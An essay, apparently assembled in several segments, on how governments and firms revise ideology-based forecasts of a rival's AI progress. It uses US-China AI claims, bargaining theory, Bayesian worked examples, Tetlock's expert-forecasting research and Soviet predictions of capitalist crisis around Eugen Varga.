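# How states and companies revise ideological forecasts of a rival's progress in AI

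## Forecasts about a rival that rest on doctrine

Governments and companies often forecast a rival's progress from what they can observe, such as factories, test results and published research. A doctrinal forecast comes instead from a theory of what kind of system the rival is, for instance that capitalism must end in collapse or that a one-party state cannot innovate. The people who hold such a forecast would lose something if it turned out wrong.

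In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, told a defence forum in California that the United States was "a couple of years ahead of China" and would not let China catch up (Breaking Defense, *‘Game on’*, 2023). Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said that China was two to two and a half years behind in artificial intelligence. He later said that he had been wrong and that new Chinese language models rivalled the best American ones (transcript in CEOInterviews, *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*).

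Raimondo's remark has the three parts that make a forecast doctrinal. First, she claimed that China would stay behind. Second, the claim rests on a theory of the two systems. In the same speech, which Inquirer's *US Commerce chief warns against China ‘threat’* also covered, she said America led in AI and chip design "because of our private sector" and told the chip executives in the room that democracy and the rule of law were good for their businesses. Third, she had a stake. That October she had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which cost those executives revenue, and she was now asking Congress for more money to enforce the restrictions.

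Raimondo's statements were partly forecast and partly promise, though. Someone certain that private enterprise wins would have less need for a ban, and she also said that China woke up every day looking for a way around the controls.

The Soviet view of capitalism is a purer case. In *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, the American diplomat George Kennan (1947) summarised the Soviet forecast that capitalism would fall because the owners of capital could not adjust to economic change. The party's whole standing was at stake, because its leadership always had to be right, so continued capitalist prosperity would have embarrassed far more people than the economists who had predicted a crisis.

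An estimate can be badly wrong without resting on doctrine. In an earlier interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*, Schmidt had put the American lead at "two or three years probably", close to Raimondo's figure. He dropped that estimate within weeks of seeing the new Chinese models. Whether a forecast is doctrinal therefore depends on how people arrived at it and what they would lose by dropping it, not on the number alone. Even Schmidt may have had some theory in the background, since he added that he had never thought such models possible. His change of mind is also one observer's impression, and it would take measurements to show how far China had caught up.

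### Belief or party line

Leaders also repeat forecasts that they do not believe. Kennan described a Soviet leadership that could put forward any thesis it found useful, change it from week to week, and require every official to accept it. An outsider who heard the same forecast from ten Soviet diplomats therefore had only one source for it. Yet Kennan did not think the leaders were simply lying. He borrowed from the historian Edward Gibbon the idea of a conscience that sleeps between self-deception and deliberate fraud, which suggests that there may be no clear answer to whether even a single leader believes a forecast.

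Foreign analysts are unsure how far Chinese leaders believe their own claims of American decline. Chinese officials and media have for years used the phrase "the East is rising and the West is declining". Cho and Le Corre's *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* calls it uncertain whether President Xi Jinping privately holds that view or uses it to shore up the Communist Party at home. Michael Swaine's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, written for China Leadership Monitor, found no open source that unambiguously quotes Xi using the phrase, but could not rule out that he had used it in internal meetings. *Occidental Fall*, by Czin and Matthias, attributes such talk to a combination of real assessments of American troubles, a Leninist habit of seeing capitalist powers as declining, and the needs of propaganda.

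Private records are somewhat better evidence of a leader's beliefs than public statements. In *The World According to Xi Jinping*, published in Foreign Affairs, the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd argues that Xi does see the United States as caught in inevitable capitalist decline, and cites a 2013 speech to party leaders that leaked three months later. But Xi gave that speech at a conference on ideology and propaganda, where a leader would be expected to set the party line, so it is firmer evidence of what he wanted the party to think than of what he thought himself.

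Archives do not always settle whether ideology drove a decision. In *Ideology and the Cold War* (1999), the historian Mark Kramer examines Soviet cables on the Korean War. Through 1949 Stalin refused Kim Il Sung's requests to attack South Korea, but in January 1950 he offered to discuss an attack, and in April he agreed to one. John Lewis Gaddis attributes the change to revolutionary enthusiasm after Mao's victory in China. Odd Arne Westad also sees ideology at work, but thinks Stalin was jealous of Mao and afraid of looking less revolutionary. Kramer finds that calculation explains the decision just as well. Stalin had read a speech by the American secretary of state that seemed to leave South Korea outside the area Washington would defend, and he kept asking for assurance that the Americans would stay out. Kramer concludes that the documents do not show whether ideology determined the decision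 or played any part in it.

What leaders spend and do can be better evidence of their beliefs than what they say, provided the act would make little sense without the belief. Raimondo complained that the bureau enforcing her export controls had the same budget as ten years earlier, about $200 million. That is odd if Washington thought the controls would decide who led in AI, but Congress sets the budget, so it is weak evidence of her own view. The ban on selling advanced chips to China is better evidence. It gave up sales for American companies, which is hard to explain unless officials believed the chips would help China a great deal. But they might also have imposed it out of fear that China would overtake the United States, so it does not show that they were confident of a lasting lead.

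### What an expectation does to bargaining

Whether leaders sincerely hold such a forecast affects when they will make a deal. The standard argument comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in which Fearon (1995) asks why states ever fight, given that fighting destroys things both sides value. Suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting itself would cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, measured as shares of whatever they are fighting over. A should accept any settlement that gives it more than *p* − *a*, and B should accept any settlement that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Since both losses are above zero, there are always settlements that both should accept.

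Fearon's illustration is a prize of $100 and a war that costs each side $20. If each has an even chance, fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain of winning, fighting looks worth $80 to each, the two together demand $160 out of $100, and no deal exists. The same arithmetic works for less extreme optimists:

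| Each side's belief that it will win | What fighting seems worth to each | What both demand together | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | $60 | Yes |
| 60% | $40 | $80 | Yes, in a narrower range |
| 75% | $55 | $110 | No |
| 100% | $80 | $160 | No |

Each side in the third row gives itself three chances in four, an ordinary degree of confidence that it could defend. But they cannot both be right, and with these costs no agreement is possible once each side puts its chances above 70 per cent.

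Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that fully rational people with the same information should reach the same probability, so two rational sides can both expect to win only if there is private information, such as a secret weapon or plan. They could resolve the disagreement by telling each other the truth, but each gains by looking stronger than it is and so has reason to bluff. Fearon sets aside two other sources of disagreement as less than fully rational: analysts cope differently with a complicated world, and people have emotional commitments, such as believing their own rhetoric about braver soldiers. Doctrinal forecasts mostly belong among these, which is a reason to expect them to be harder to correct than disagreements caused by secrecy, since two governments could share every fact they have and still interpret those facts through different theories.

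The argument changes when power is shifting over time. A side that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait, because it will get better terms later. Kennan saw this in Moscow, where leaders who thought capitalism was doomed anyway were in "no hurry about it". A side that expects to weaken has a reason not to wait. It might accept a promise that the rising side will not exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise. Fearon stresses that such a state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. He cites German leaders in 1914, who ran great risks partly because they expected Russia to keep growing stronger.

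Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculates how large a shift in power must be for the declining side to prefer war. Suppose war destroys a fraction *d* of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning will jump by Δ in the next period. If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining side prefers to fight now whenever Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war destroys a tenth of what is at stake, a jump of just over 11 percentage points is enough. The same rise spread over many periods need not lead to war.

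Correcting a doctrinal forecast may be risky. Two governments that each expect the other to decline may both wait for years because each thinks time favors it, though neither will concede much. If one of them then learns that its rival is gaining fast, it has to hurry instead of waiting. Powell gives a related warning from 1939. Britain grew surer of Hitler's aims after he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, and this better information brought war closer because Britain learned that it would rather fight him than satisfy him.

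The timing argument also makes behaviour harder to read, because the same naval patrols could come from confidence or from worry. Cho and Le Corre expect that a Beijing convinced of American decline would push harder against Washington, and they list signs to watch for, such as more military activity around Taiwan. But a government confident that time is on its side could just as well hold back. In one of their own scenarios, China escalates to act before the United States recovers, as a government would if it thought its chance was slipping away.

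This concerns states and wars, and it applies only loosely to companies, which cannot invade each other. But two firms that each expect to win a costly race will have the same difficulty agreeing to slow it down.

### Terms for forecasts about AI

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The *lag* is the time between a capability first appearing in the leader's models and appearing in the follower's, so Schmidt's "two to two and a half years" is a lag. Raimondo's "couple of years" is vaguer. The Washington Times (2023) printed it after a sentence about semiconductor design, whereas Breaking Defense quotes her going on to mention supercomputing, AI technology and AI chips. A country can be years behind in making chips but much closer in the models it trains on them, so the size of a claimed lead depends on what is being compared.

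Since 2022, the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These export controls make forecasts about China harder to test, because they are meant to make the forecast that China will stay behind come true. If China does stay behind, the cause could be its political system or its lack of chips, and the lag alone isn't enough to tell which.

An *open-weight model* has published trained parameters, so anyone can run and test it. Outsiders can then measure a follower's progress without relying on the follower's claims, although a developer may keep a stronger model private. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower that closes the gap this way has shown that it can learn from the leader, which is weaker evidence that it could have closed the gap alone.

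*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Definitions vary a good deal, so a forecast of who will reach AGI first means little unless the forecaster specifies one. Fearon's bargaining argument also applies to AI most directly here. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses that argument to examine the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. It concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant, mostly because no state could credibly promise to restrain itself afterwards. This conclusion depends on rivals expecting a sudden and very large shift in power. Leaders who expect AI to spread slowly, or expect the lag between rivals to stay short, have much less reason to strike.

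### A doctrinal forecast can be true

Forecasts that rest on doctrine can still be correct. Kennan made one himself. He thought it a strong possibility that Soviet power carried "the seeds of its own decay", which is what the Soviets believed about capitalism, and he expected steady American containment to encourage the regime's breakup or gradual mellowing. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. His case for containment relied on a theory of the Soviet system, but he had also observed an exhausted population, an economy that built steel mills and neglected roads, and a party that had changed leaders only once, with enormous damage.

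It is less clear how much credit the theory deserves. Kennan asked his readers to imagine containing the Soviet Union for ten to fifteen years, and it lasted forty-four more. He singled out the succession to Stalin as a moment that might shake the state to its foundations, but the state outlived Stalin by nearly four decades. He acknowledged that his suspicion of decay could be neither proved nor disproved. His forecast of "breakup or mellowing" had no date and fit so many possible histories that it is hard to say what event, in 1960 or 1975, should have made him give it up.

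## Why failed predictions often leave the doctrine standing

Kennan put no probability on Soviet breakup. A forecaster who does give probabilities can use Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. The rule is simplest with odds. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim holds it at odds of 9 to 1, and new evidence multiplies those odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

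The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of one and should change nobody's mind, however dramatic it looks. *Disconfirming evidence* has a ratio below one. The *prior* is the probability someone gives the claim before seeing the evidence, 90% here.

Suppose a government is 90% sure that its rival will stay two years behind in AI, and the rival then releases a model that is only months behind. Officials think such a model had a 5% chance of appearing if their forecast was right and a 60% chance if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 5/60, or one twelfth, so this single release should lower their odds that the forecast is right from 9 to 1 to 0.75 to 1, or a probability of about 43%.

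Now suppose the same officials had always allowed a 30% chance that the rival could copy the leader's models, and thought a rival able to copy would have a 60% chance of producing a close model, even if it could never have built one alone. If the forecast is right, the chance of a close model is then 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 60% = 21.5%. The likelihood ratio rises to 0.36, and confidence in the forecast falls only to about 76%. Copying is here an *auxiliary hypothesis*, a side explanation that lets a forecast survive a failed prediction. Because copying accounts for 18 of the 21.5 points, officials who keep the forecast should now be about 84% sure that the rival can copy, up from 30%.

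That growth blunts the next surprise. The table continues the example with further models, each as close as the first.

| Close models so far | Confidence if officials rule out copying | Confidence if they gave copying a 30% chance | Belief in copying among those who keep the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 1 | 43% | 76% | 84% |
| 2 | 6% | 73% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 73% | 99.9% |

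Confidence in the third column never drops below 73%, however many close models the rival releases. Once officials are sure the rival is copying, another close model is equally likely whether their forecast is right or wrong, so it is no evidence either way.

Every step follows the rule, but the forecast's meaning has changed. The officials first expected the rival to stay two years behind. The rival now has three models only months behind, so that forecast was wrong, however the rival produced them. The officials now claim only that the rival would be two years behind if it had to work alone. That may be true and worth knowing, but if they chose a policy because they expected a two-year lead, they need to reconsider it, because that lead is gone.

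### When it is reasonable to blame something else

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that no experiment tests a single hypothesis. A prediction always depends on several assumptions, and when it fails, the physicist learns that at least one of them is wrong but not which. In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Gershman (2018) uses Bayes' rule to divide the blame among the assumptions. He aims to explain, without assuming that people are being foolish, why their beliefs are so hard to shift.

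He borrows a simplified formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let *h* be the core belief and *a* an assumption that, together with *h*, rules out the event that has just happened. Then

new P(*h*) = P(*h*) × (1 − P(*a*|*h*)) ÷ (1 − P(*a*|*h*) × P(*h*))

where P(*a*|*h*) is how far a believer in *h* also trusts *a*. In the example, *h* is the forecast and *a* is the assumption that the rival cannot copy, which believers trust at 70%. The formula gives 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.63), or 73%. That matches the floor in the table, because the formula treats a close model as impossible, not just unlikely, for a backward rival that cannot copy.

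A failed prediction mostly casts doubt on whichever assumption was less certain to begin with. After seeing the same model and making the same allowance for copying, a government that was 90% sure of the forecast would fall to 73%, while one that was 50% sure would fall to 23%. The gap between them would grow from 40 points to 50, though neither would have made a mistake.

The protection Gershman describes holds only if the core belief starts strong, the available side explanations are few, and each of them makes the surprising event close to certain. If copying would produce a close model only 20% of the time, confidence in the worked example would drop to 59% instead of 76%. Gershman argues that ordinary human theories tend to meet these conditions. He cites experiments in which four-year-olds, shown a cause that worked only some of the time, inferred that something hidden was blocking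 it rather than attributing the failures to chance.

Believers can also blame the source of the evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each group came away more convinced of its own view. Jern and colleagues later showed that this response, which psychologists had long considered irrational, can follow from Bayes' rule if readers suspect researchers of slanting their results. Such readers take a study that contradicts their view as evidence of slanted research. A government that thinks its rival fakes test scores can reason the same way about each new score.

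Mandelbaum, a philosopher at the City University of New York, doubts that people revise beliefs in anything like this way. He compares belief revision to an immune system that protects a person's sense of self. One result that Gershman discusses seems to support Mandelbaum's view. Eil and Rao told people how they ranked against others in intelligence and looks. People followed Bayes' rule when the news was good and discounted it when it was bad. Those who suspected that they ranked near the bottom were willing to pay not to find out. Distrust of the feedback could explain the discounting but not the paying, since someone who expects to learn nothing from a test has no reason to spend money avoiding it.

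Gershman argues that resisting disconfirming evidence does not prove irrationality. He calls it an open question whether people are rational in this way, and notes that nobody has yet run the systematic test, which would measure people's priors, side explanations and likelihoods separately. In laboratory tests, people generally use both their priors and the evidence, but not in the proportions Bayes' rule requires.

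### Telling an explanation from an excuse

An honest reasoner and an evasive one may offer the same excuse for a failed prediction, so it helps to look at what they do with it afterwards. In Gershman's main example, Uranus did not move as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. In 1845 Le Verrier and Adams each calculated that an unseen planet would account for the difference, and a year later astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, which several astronomers reported seeing. He died still believing in it, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

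Le Verrier's explanation was not evasive, because it predicted a new planet, Vulcan, in a particular region where others could look for it. The prediction was wrong. The philosopher Imre Lakatos considered a theory healthy if the "protective belt" of side explanations around its core belief kept producing new predictions, some of which came true. Those predictions also need reliable checks, since astronomers who expected to find Vulcan reported seeing it.

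*When Rituals Fail*, an article applying Gershman's argument to religion, describes people who perform a rainmaking ritual and get no rain. They may conclude that somebody in the community has secretly broken a taboo. If the only way to check for a culprit is to wait and see whether it rains, the explanation predicts nothing beyond the failure it was meant to explain.

The copying explanation can be checked. A rival that depends on copying should rarely be first with a new capability, and it should fall back if the leader cuts off access to its models. Suppose the government that was 76% confident after the first close model then blocks copying completely. If another close model appears anyway, the old likelihood ratio of one twelfth applies again and confidence should drop to 21%. If the rival falls behind, confidence should rise to about 88%. Copying counts as an explanation if officials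 would accept either result, but they have stopped testing the forecast if they respond to a second close model by supposing some further, undetectable kind of copying.

People tend to overlook that an account becomes less probable with each side explanation it depends on. Three independent side explanations that each have a 30% chance of being true have less than a 3% chance of all being true. Gershman sees explanations pile up this way in conspiracy theories, where each doubtful claim needs another to support it.

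Believers may also treat a case that contradicts the doctrine as an exception. Weber and Crocker (1983), whose experiments Gershman describes, found that people revised a stereotype more when the contrary traits were spread over many members of a group than when a few members had them all. People put those few in a category of their own. Believers may do the same with a company that produces all of a rival country's impressive models. The company may really be an exception, but anyone who says so should expect no other company in that country to produce comparable models.

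### Experts who were wrong about the Soviet Union

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying failed forecasts while watching political advisers in the 1980s. In *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), he recalled that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous fool and conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union collapsed, both camps found reasons why they had not really been mistaken.

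*Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, summarises a 1999 paper in which Tetlock asked foreign policy experts for forecasts with probabilities attached and compared them with what happened. In 1988, he asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. Overall, experts who were at least 80% sure were right 45% of the time. Yet those whose forecasts were wrong remained nearly as confident in their understanding of politics as those who had been right.

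Some experts who had predicted that Soviet communism would survive answered that prediction in politics is impossible, even though they had given their own forecasts high probabilities. Others said they had been almost right, because the plotters who moved against Gorbachev in 1991 might have saved communism. That is a fair point about history. But if near misses count, the experts who had predicted the collapse were almost wrong and should have become less confident, though they very rarely said so.

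Tetlock also asked experts how they would react if a research team announced new evidence on a historical question, and randomly varied which side the evidence favoured. They looked hard for flaws only when the evidence contradicted their views, and because the slant was random, the quality of the research cannot explain the difference. But some extra suspicion of a surprising result is reasonable, as Gershman's argument implies, so this double standard does not by itself prove bias.

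In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock tested whether experts changed their minds as much as they should after an event, by having them commit to estimates in advance. The whole study followed 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics. For this part, he asked experts how sure they were of their own view of a situation, how likely an outcome was if that view was right, and how likely it was if the main rival view was right. After the event he asked again how sure they were, and compared the change with what Bayes' rule required given their earlier estimates.

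Philip Tetlock divided experts by style of thinking, using Isaiah Berlin's labels. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many smaller ones and qualify what they say. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, foxes who were surprised by an outcome revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed.

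The government that should drop from 90% to 43% would end at about 62% if it shifted as much as the average fox, and at about 81% if it shifted as much as the average hedgehog. Staying at 81% would be correct for someone who had thought beforehand that there was a 43% chance of a side explanation such as copying. But that person should also have given the close model about a 28% chance of appearing, not 5%. Tetlock's method detects an allowance added afterwards, because one made in advance would already be included in the expert's original probabilities.

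Experts may not have thought of copying until it happened, and Bayes' rule does not cover an explanation that nobody had in mind. At best, they can estimate how likely they would have found it had someone suggested it earlier, and hindsight may bias that estimate. Some of the shortfall that Tetlock measured may therefore come from failures of imagination rather than a refusal to learn. But this does not as easily explain why hedgehogs lagged so far behind foxes, or why some hedgehogs revised their beliefs in the wrong direction.

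Chapter 4 of the book catalogues the defences experts gave for their failed forecasts. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, lists three of them: the close call, bad luck, and being off on timing. Experts also blamed outside shocks that no theory of the country could have foreseen. Any of these defences can be true, but being off on timing is the most convenient for defending a doctrine, because a forecast that capitalism will collapse or that a rival will stagnate can be called late indefinitely. Unless the defender gives a new date, events can no longer refute the forecast.

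In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson reported an objection to the verdict on hedgehogs from a colleague, John Cochrane. Cochrane argued that nobody can do well at the unconditional predictions Tetlock asked for, but that hedgehogs are good at conditional ones, such as what happens to national output if the government spends heavily. The journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that Tetlock's book and a later symposium had already considered each of Cochrane's defences.

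Cochrane has a point that policy depends on conditional forecasts, but they also give a doctrine's defenders one more way to explain a failed prediction. Someone who predicted that a rival would stay behind if export controls were strict can respond to any surprise by saying that the controls were not strict enough. To prevent this, the forecaster would have to say beforehand how strict the controls need to be.

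The experts in the study also worked alone, which Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* calls "hardly the ideal forecasting method". Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments let people work in teams. The experts' individual results are therefore a poor guide to how well a government could forecast if it organised the work well. The degree of overconfidence also varies. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events to which experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time, a much milder error than the 45% in the 1999 paper.

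### What leaders and intelligence agencies notice

Unlike Tetlock's experts, who were shown the outcome, leaders watching a rival have to decide which of thousands of reports deserve attention. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that leaders fit incoming information to the picture they already have. He did not think this was simply a fault, since a single report means little without some theory to interpret it, and scientists do the same.

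Jervis was particularly concerned about evidence that arrives in small pieces, because leaders can dismiss each piece as too minor to matter, when the same information arriving all at once would have forced them to think again. Under Bayes' rule, the evidence should change their confidence by the same amount either way. Ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, should together lower a government's confidence from 90% to 49%. An official who correctly judges each report to be weak, and so ignores it, stays at 90%, which is 41 points too high.

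Jervis's example of someone who got the answer right is Robert Vansittart, a British official who opposed the appeasement of Nazi Germany. Vansittart decided that Hitler was aggressive within months of Hitler taking office. Jervis found no sign that he then weighed each German action against the appeasers' explanations, and Vansittart was no more open to evidence than they were. This makes failed forecasts harder to study, because stubborn people who turned out to be right look far-sighted afterwards, and few people examine how they reasoned.

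Jervis's later book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) describes a plausible belief about the shah of Iran that only his fall could disprove, by which time it was too late. In 1978, American analysts thought he would crack down if the protests against him became truly dangerous, so they took his restraint as a sign that he was not in serious trouble.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) covers which signs leaders and agencies use to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. It draws on 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from three cases: the Carter administration as relations with Moscow broke down, the Reagan administration at the end of the Cold War, and British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s.

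Yarhi-Milo found that leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, especially personal impressions. They sometimes overlooked costly signals, acts that should be the most informative because they are hard to fake. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with her, leaders also often ignored their own experts' evaluations, while intelligence analysts concentrated on things like military capability. Yarhi-Milo partly attributes the analysts' habits to the interests and practices of their organisations. An agency notices what it has the people and equipment to count, so one that can count a rival's chips will probably forecast its AI from chips and may be slow to notice a cheaper way of training models.

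Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev helped persuade him, correctly, that Soviet intentions had changed. Analysts who watched the Soviet arsenal had less reason to think so, because most of the weapons were still there. Reagan's case therefore does not show that leaders should trust their analysts more and their impressions less, though impressions can also mislead, as Neville Chamberlain's did when he met Hitler.

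The documents Yarhi-Milo studied strongly supported her account and gave mixed support to two competing ones, in which observers judge an adversary mainly by its costly actions or by its military strength. So those kinds of evidence still had some influence. All three cases come from two democracies, and they concern what an adversary wanted, not how fast its technology was improving. They don't show whether leaders in a one-party state behave the same way, or whether anyone judges a rival's laboratories as they judge its intentions.

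### How organisations protect a forecast

An organisation can hold on to a forecast after many of its members have begun to doubt it, partly because subordinates shape their reports to please. Suppose an analyst looks for signs of a close rival model and, as in the first example, has a 5% chance of finding them if the forecast is right and a 60% chance if it is wrong. If the analyst honestly reports finding none, a leader who was 90% confident in the forecast should become about 96% confident. Now suppose the analyst suppresses bad news four times out of five. A reassuring report then arrives 99% of the time if the forecast is right and 88% of the time if it is wrong, so it should raise the leader's confidence only to about 91%. A leader who does not know about the suppression will still become about 96% confident.

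Suppression makes bad news five times rarer whether or not the forecast is right, so an unwelcome report that does get through still has a likelihood ratio of one twelfth. A leader who knows that staff hide unwelcome findings should therefore ignore most of the reassurance but give a single unwelcome report its full weight. Leaders seldom do this, perhaps because it means admitting that their staff are afraid of them.

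Careers also help a doctrine survive failed predictions. Caplan thought Tetlock's experts would have been more modest if they had bet money, and cited an experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini. Participants chose between a prize for scoring in the top half on a vocabulary test and an even chance of the same prize. With a real $10 at stake, their choices on an unfamiliar test shifted from overconfidence to underconfidence. This is some evidence that stakes matter, though underconfidence is also an error. When Caplan imagined being asked to bet on his own claim, he gave it a 75% chance of being right.

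Analysts inside a ministry or company also often have reasons not to correct a forecast. Those whose reputation or department was built on it lose by correcting it, and may lose nothing by being wrong along with everyone else. If managers promote people who share the forecast, the senior staff will eventually consist of sincere believers, whose agreement gives an outsider little more evidence than that of Kennan's ten Soviet diplomats.

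Punishing one dissenter also discourages others from speaking. When the Soviet economist Eugen Varga suggested after the war that capitalism might put off its crisis, the authorities shut his institute, and other economists could see the risk of dissent without being punished themselves. Afterwards, their silence was little evidence of whether they agreed. The leadership had made its own sources less informative and would have found this hard to detect.

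Finally, officials may fear that the rival has planted the evidence. Suppose an honest source would report that the rival has a powerful new model 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. A report from that source multiplies the odds that the claim is true by eight. If there is a 50% chance that the rival controls the source and would have it send the same report 80% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, the report multiplies the odds by only about 1.8. Officials who are more confident that the rival controls the source can ignore almost anything it sends.

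The fear of planted intelligence is often justified. In 1943 British intelligence left false invasion plans on a corpse for the Germans to find, and the Germans believed them. But suspicion that falls only on unwelcome reports protects existing beliefs, as a doctrine does. Stalin received repeated warnings in 1941 that Germany was about to attack. He suspected that Britain wanted to drag him into its war, which fit a theory that capitalist powers would always try to do so. On 17 June, five days before Germany invaded, he called a Soviet agent in the German air force's headquarters a spreader of disinformation.

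Officials have less room to suspect a hoax when a rival's model is open-weight, because their government can test it. But the test does not show how the rival trained the model, so an official who no longer suspects a hoax can still say that the rival copied.

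## Soviet forecasts of a capitalist crisis, 1944–1961

After the Second World War, Soviet leaders had little reason to fear being deceived about their rival's economy, because it published its own figures on output and jobs. In the CIA's secret study *Soviet Views on Capitalism* (1956), analysts credited the Kremlin with unparalleled success in gathering facts about foreign industry. They thought it was much harder for Moscow to judge whether Western growth was healthy or would end in a crash, and Soviet officials approached that question through doctrine.

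### The general crisis of capitalism

The doctrine came mainly from Lenin's *Imperialism*, written in 1916. In this doctrine, capitalist firms produce more than their underpaid workers can buy, causing slumps that Marxists call crises of overproduction. Capitalists then look for markets abroad. Because their countries grow at different speeds, no agreement to share those markets can last, and the powers fight wars that weaken them until the workers take over. Lenin was arguing against the Marxists Karl Kautsky, who thought the capitalist powers might exploit the world together in peace, and Rudolf Hilferding, who thought big business might make capitalism more stable.

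Soviet writers called the whole period of decline the *general crisis of capitalism* and dated it from the First World War and the Russian Revolution. An ordinary slump might end after a year or two, but they expected the general crisis to include many slumps, each worse than the last. A recovery was therefore evidence against a predicted slump but not against the general crisis.

Soviet leaders used this theory to make three predictions about the United States after 1945. The economy would slump because factories that had grown enormously during the war would lose their military orders. Millions of people would lose their jobs. The United States would also quarrel with Britain and the other capitalist powers over markets.

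Many non-Marxists also expected a slump. In August 1945 the American government's reconversion office warned that eight million people could be out of work by the following spring. Unemployment averaged only about 2.3 million in 1946. American officials could easily drop the forecast, but Soviet leaders had more at stake. In November 1946 Andrei Zhdanov, the Politburo member who was then purging Soviet culture of Western influence, told an audience in Moscow that the end of the war had closed Western factories and increased unemployment.

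### What Varga predicted

Eugen Varga was the leading Soviet expert on capitalist economies. He had been finance commissar in Hungary's short-lived communist government of 1919, and later directed Moscow's Institute of World Economy and World Politics, which reported to the Soviet leadership on foreign economies. He was not known for defying that leadership, and Leon Trotsky had called him a "theoretical Polonius" who could prove with statistics that a cloud looked like whatever the prince wanted.

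Varga's institute had already found a way to report news that contradicted Soviet doctrine. According to the CIA, Stalin reportedly complained before the war that the economic intelligence he received was propaganda. The institute's staff then began sending him quotations from the capitalist press, with a warning that they were "bourgeois propaganda".

During the war the party's Central Committee commissioned Varga to study its effect on capitalism. His institute's journal began publishing chapters in December 1944, and they drew little criticism. He finished the book, *Changes in the Economy of Capitalism as a Result of the Second World War*, in December 1945. According to the American scholar Frederick Barghoorn's *The Varga Discussion and Its Significance* (1948), the authorities approved it for printing in September 1946 and the publisher issued 25,000 copies.

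Varga's main claim was that capitalist governments had become the biggest buyers in their economies during the war, kept demand above supply, and directed labour and materials to where the army needed them. They sometimes overruled the big monopolies to do so, he argued, because losing the war would have been worse for capitalists as a class than losing some profits. Varga did not call this planning in the Soviet sense, since the factories stayed in private hands. He expected governments to regulate less in peacetime, though still more than before the war, and to take up planning again when the next crisis approached.

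He also predicted that the United States, Canada and the neutral countries would prosper for two or three years and then have a routine crisis of overproduction. He thought a severe worldwide depression could not come until Europe and Asia had rebuilt their industries with the help of American loans, which would take at least ten years.

Varga's forecast was still doctrinal, since he expected a great depression eventually. But it was more useful than the official one, because anyone could check its first ten years. It was also awkward for Soviet policy, because a decade of stable capitalism would give Moscow less reason to rely on foreign revolutions and more reason to bargain with Western governments.

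Other parts of Varga's book also caused trouble. He thought that colonies such as India, which had lent money to Britain during the war, were gaining independence. He classed the new Soviet-dominated states of Eastern Europe as "state capitalism", halfway to socialism, and thought their economies were too small to affect the world balance much.

### From discussion to recantation, 1947–1949

On 7, 14 and 21 May 1947, some twenty Soviet scholars met to discuss Varga's book. Konstantin Ostrovityanov, head of the rival Institute of Economics, chaired the meeting. According to Evans, in *Debate in the Soviet Union?*, Stalin had decided to hold it. Most speakers attacked Varga's views on the state, planning and the colonies, and his failure to discuss the general crisis. They spent little time on his dates, the part that events could test. A few colleagues defended him, and the meeting reached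 no agreed conclusion.

Varga conceded almost nothing except on Eastern Europe. He told the meeting that it would be dishonest to "admit this or that accusation" while privately rejecting it.

On 8 May, the day after the first session, *Pravda* published a conversation between Stalin and the American politician Harold Stassen. Stalin had asked several times whether America was about to have an economic crisis. Stassen said it was not, because Americans had learned from the Great Depression and would go on regulating their economy, and Stalin agreed. He may have done so out of politeness, but his persistence suggests that he did not think the doctrine had already answered the question.

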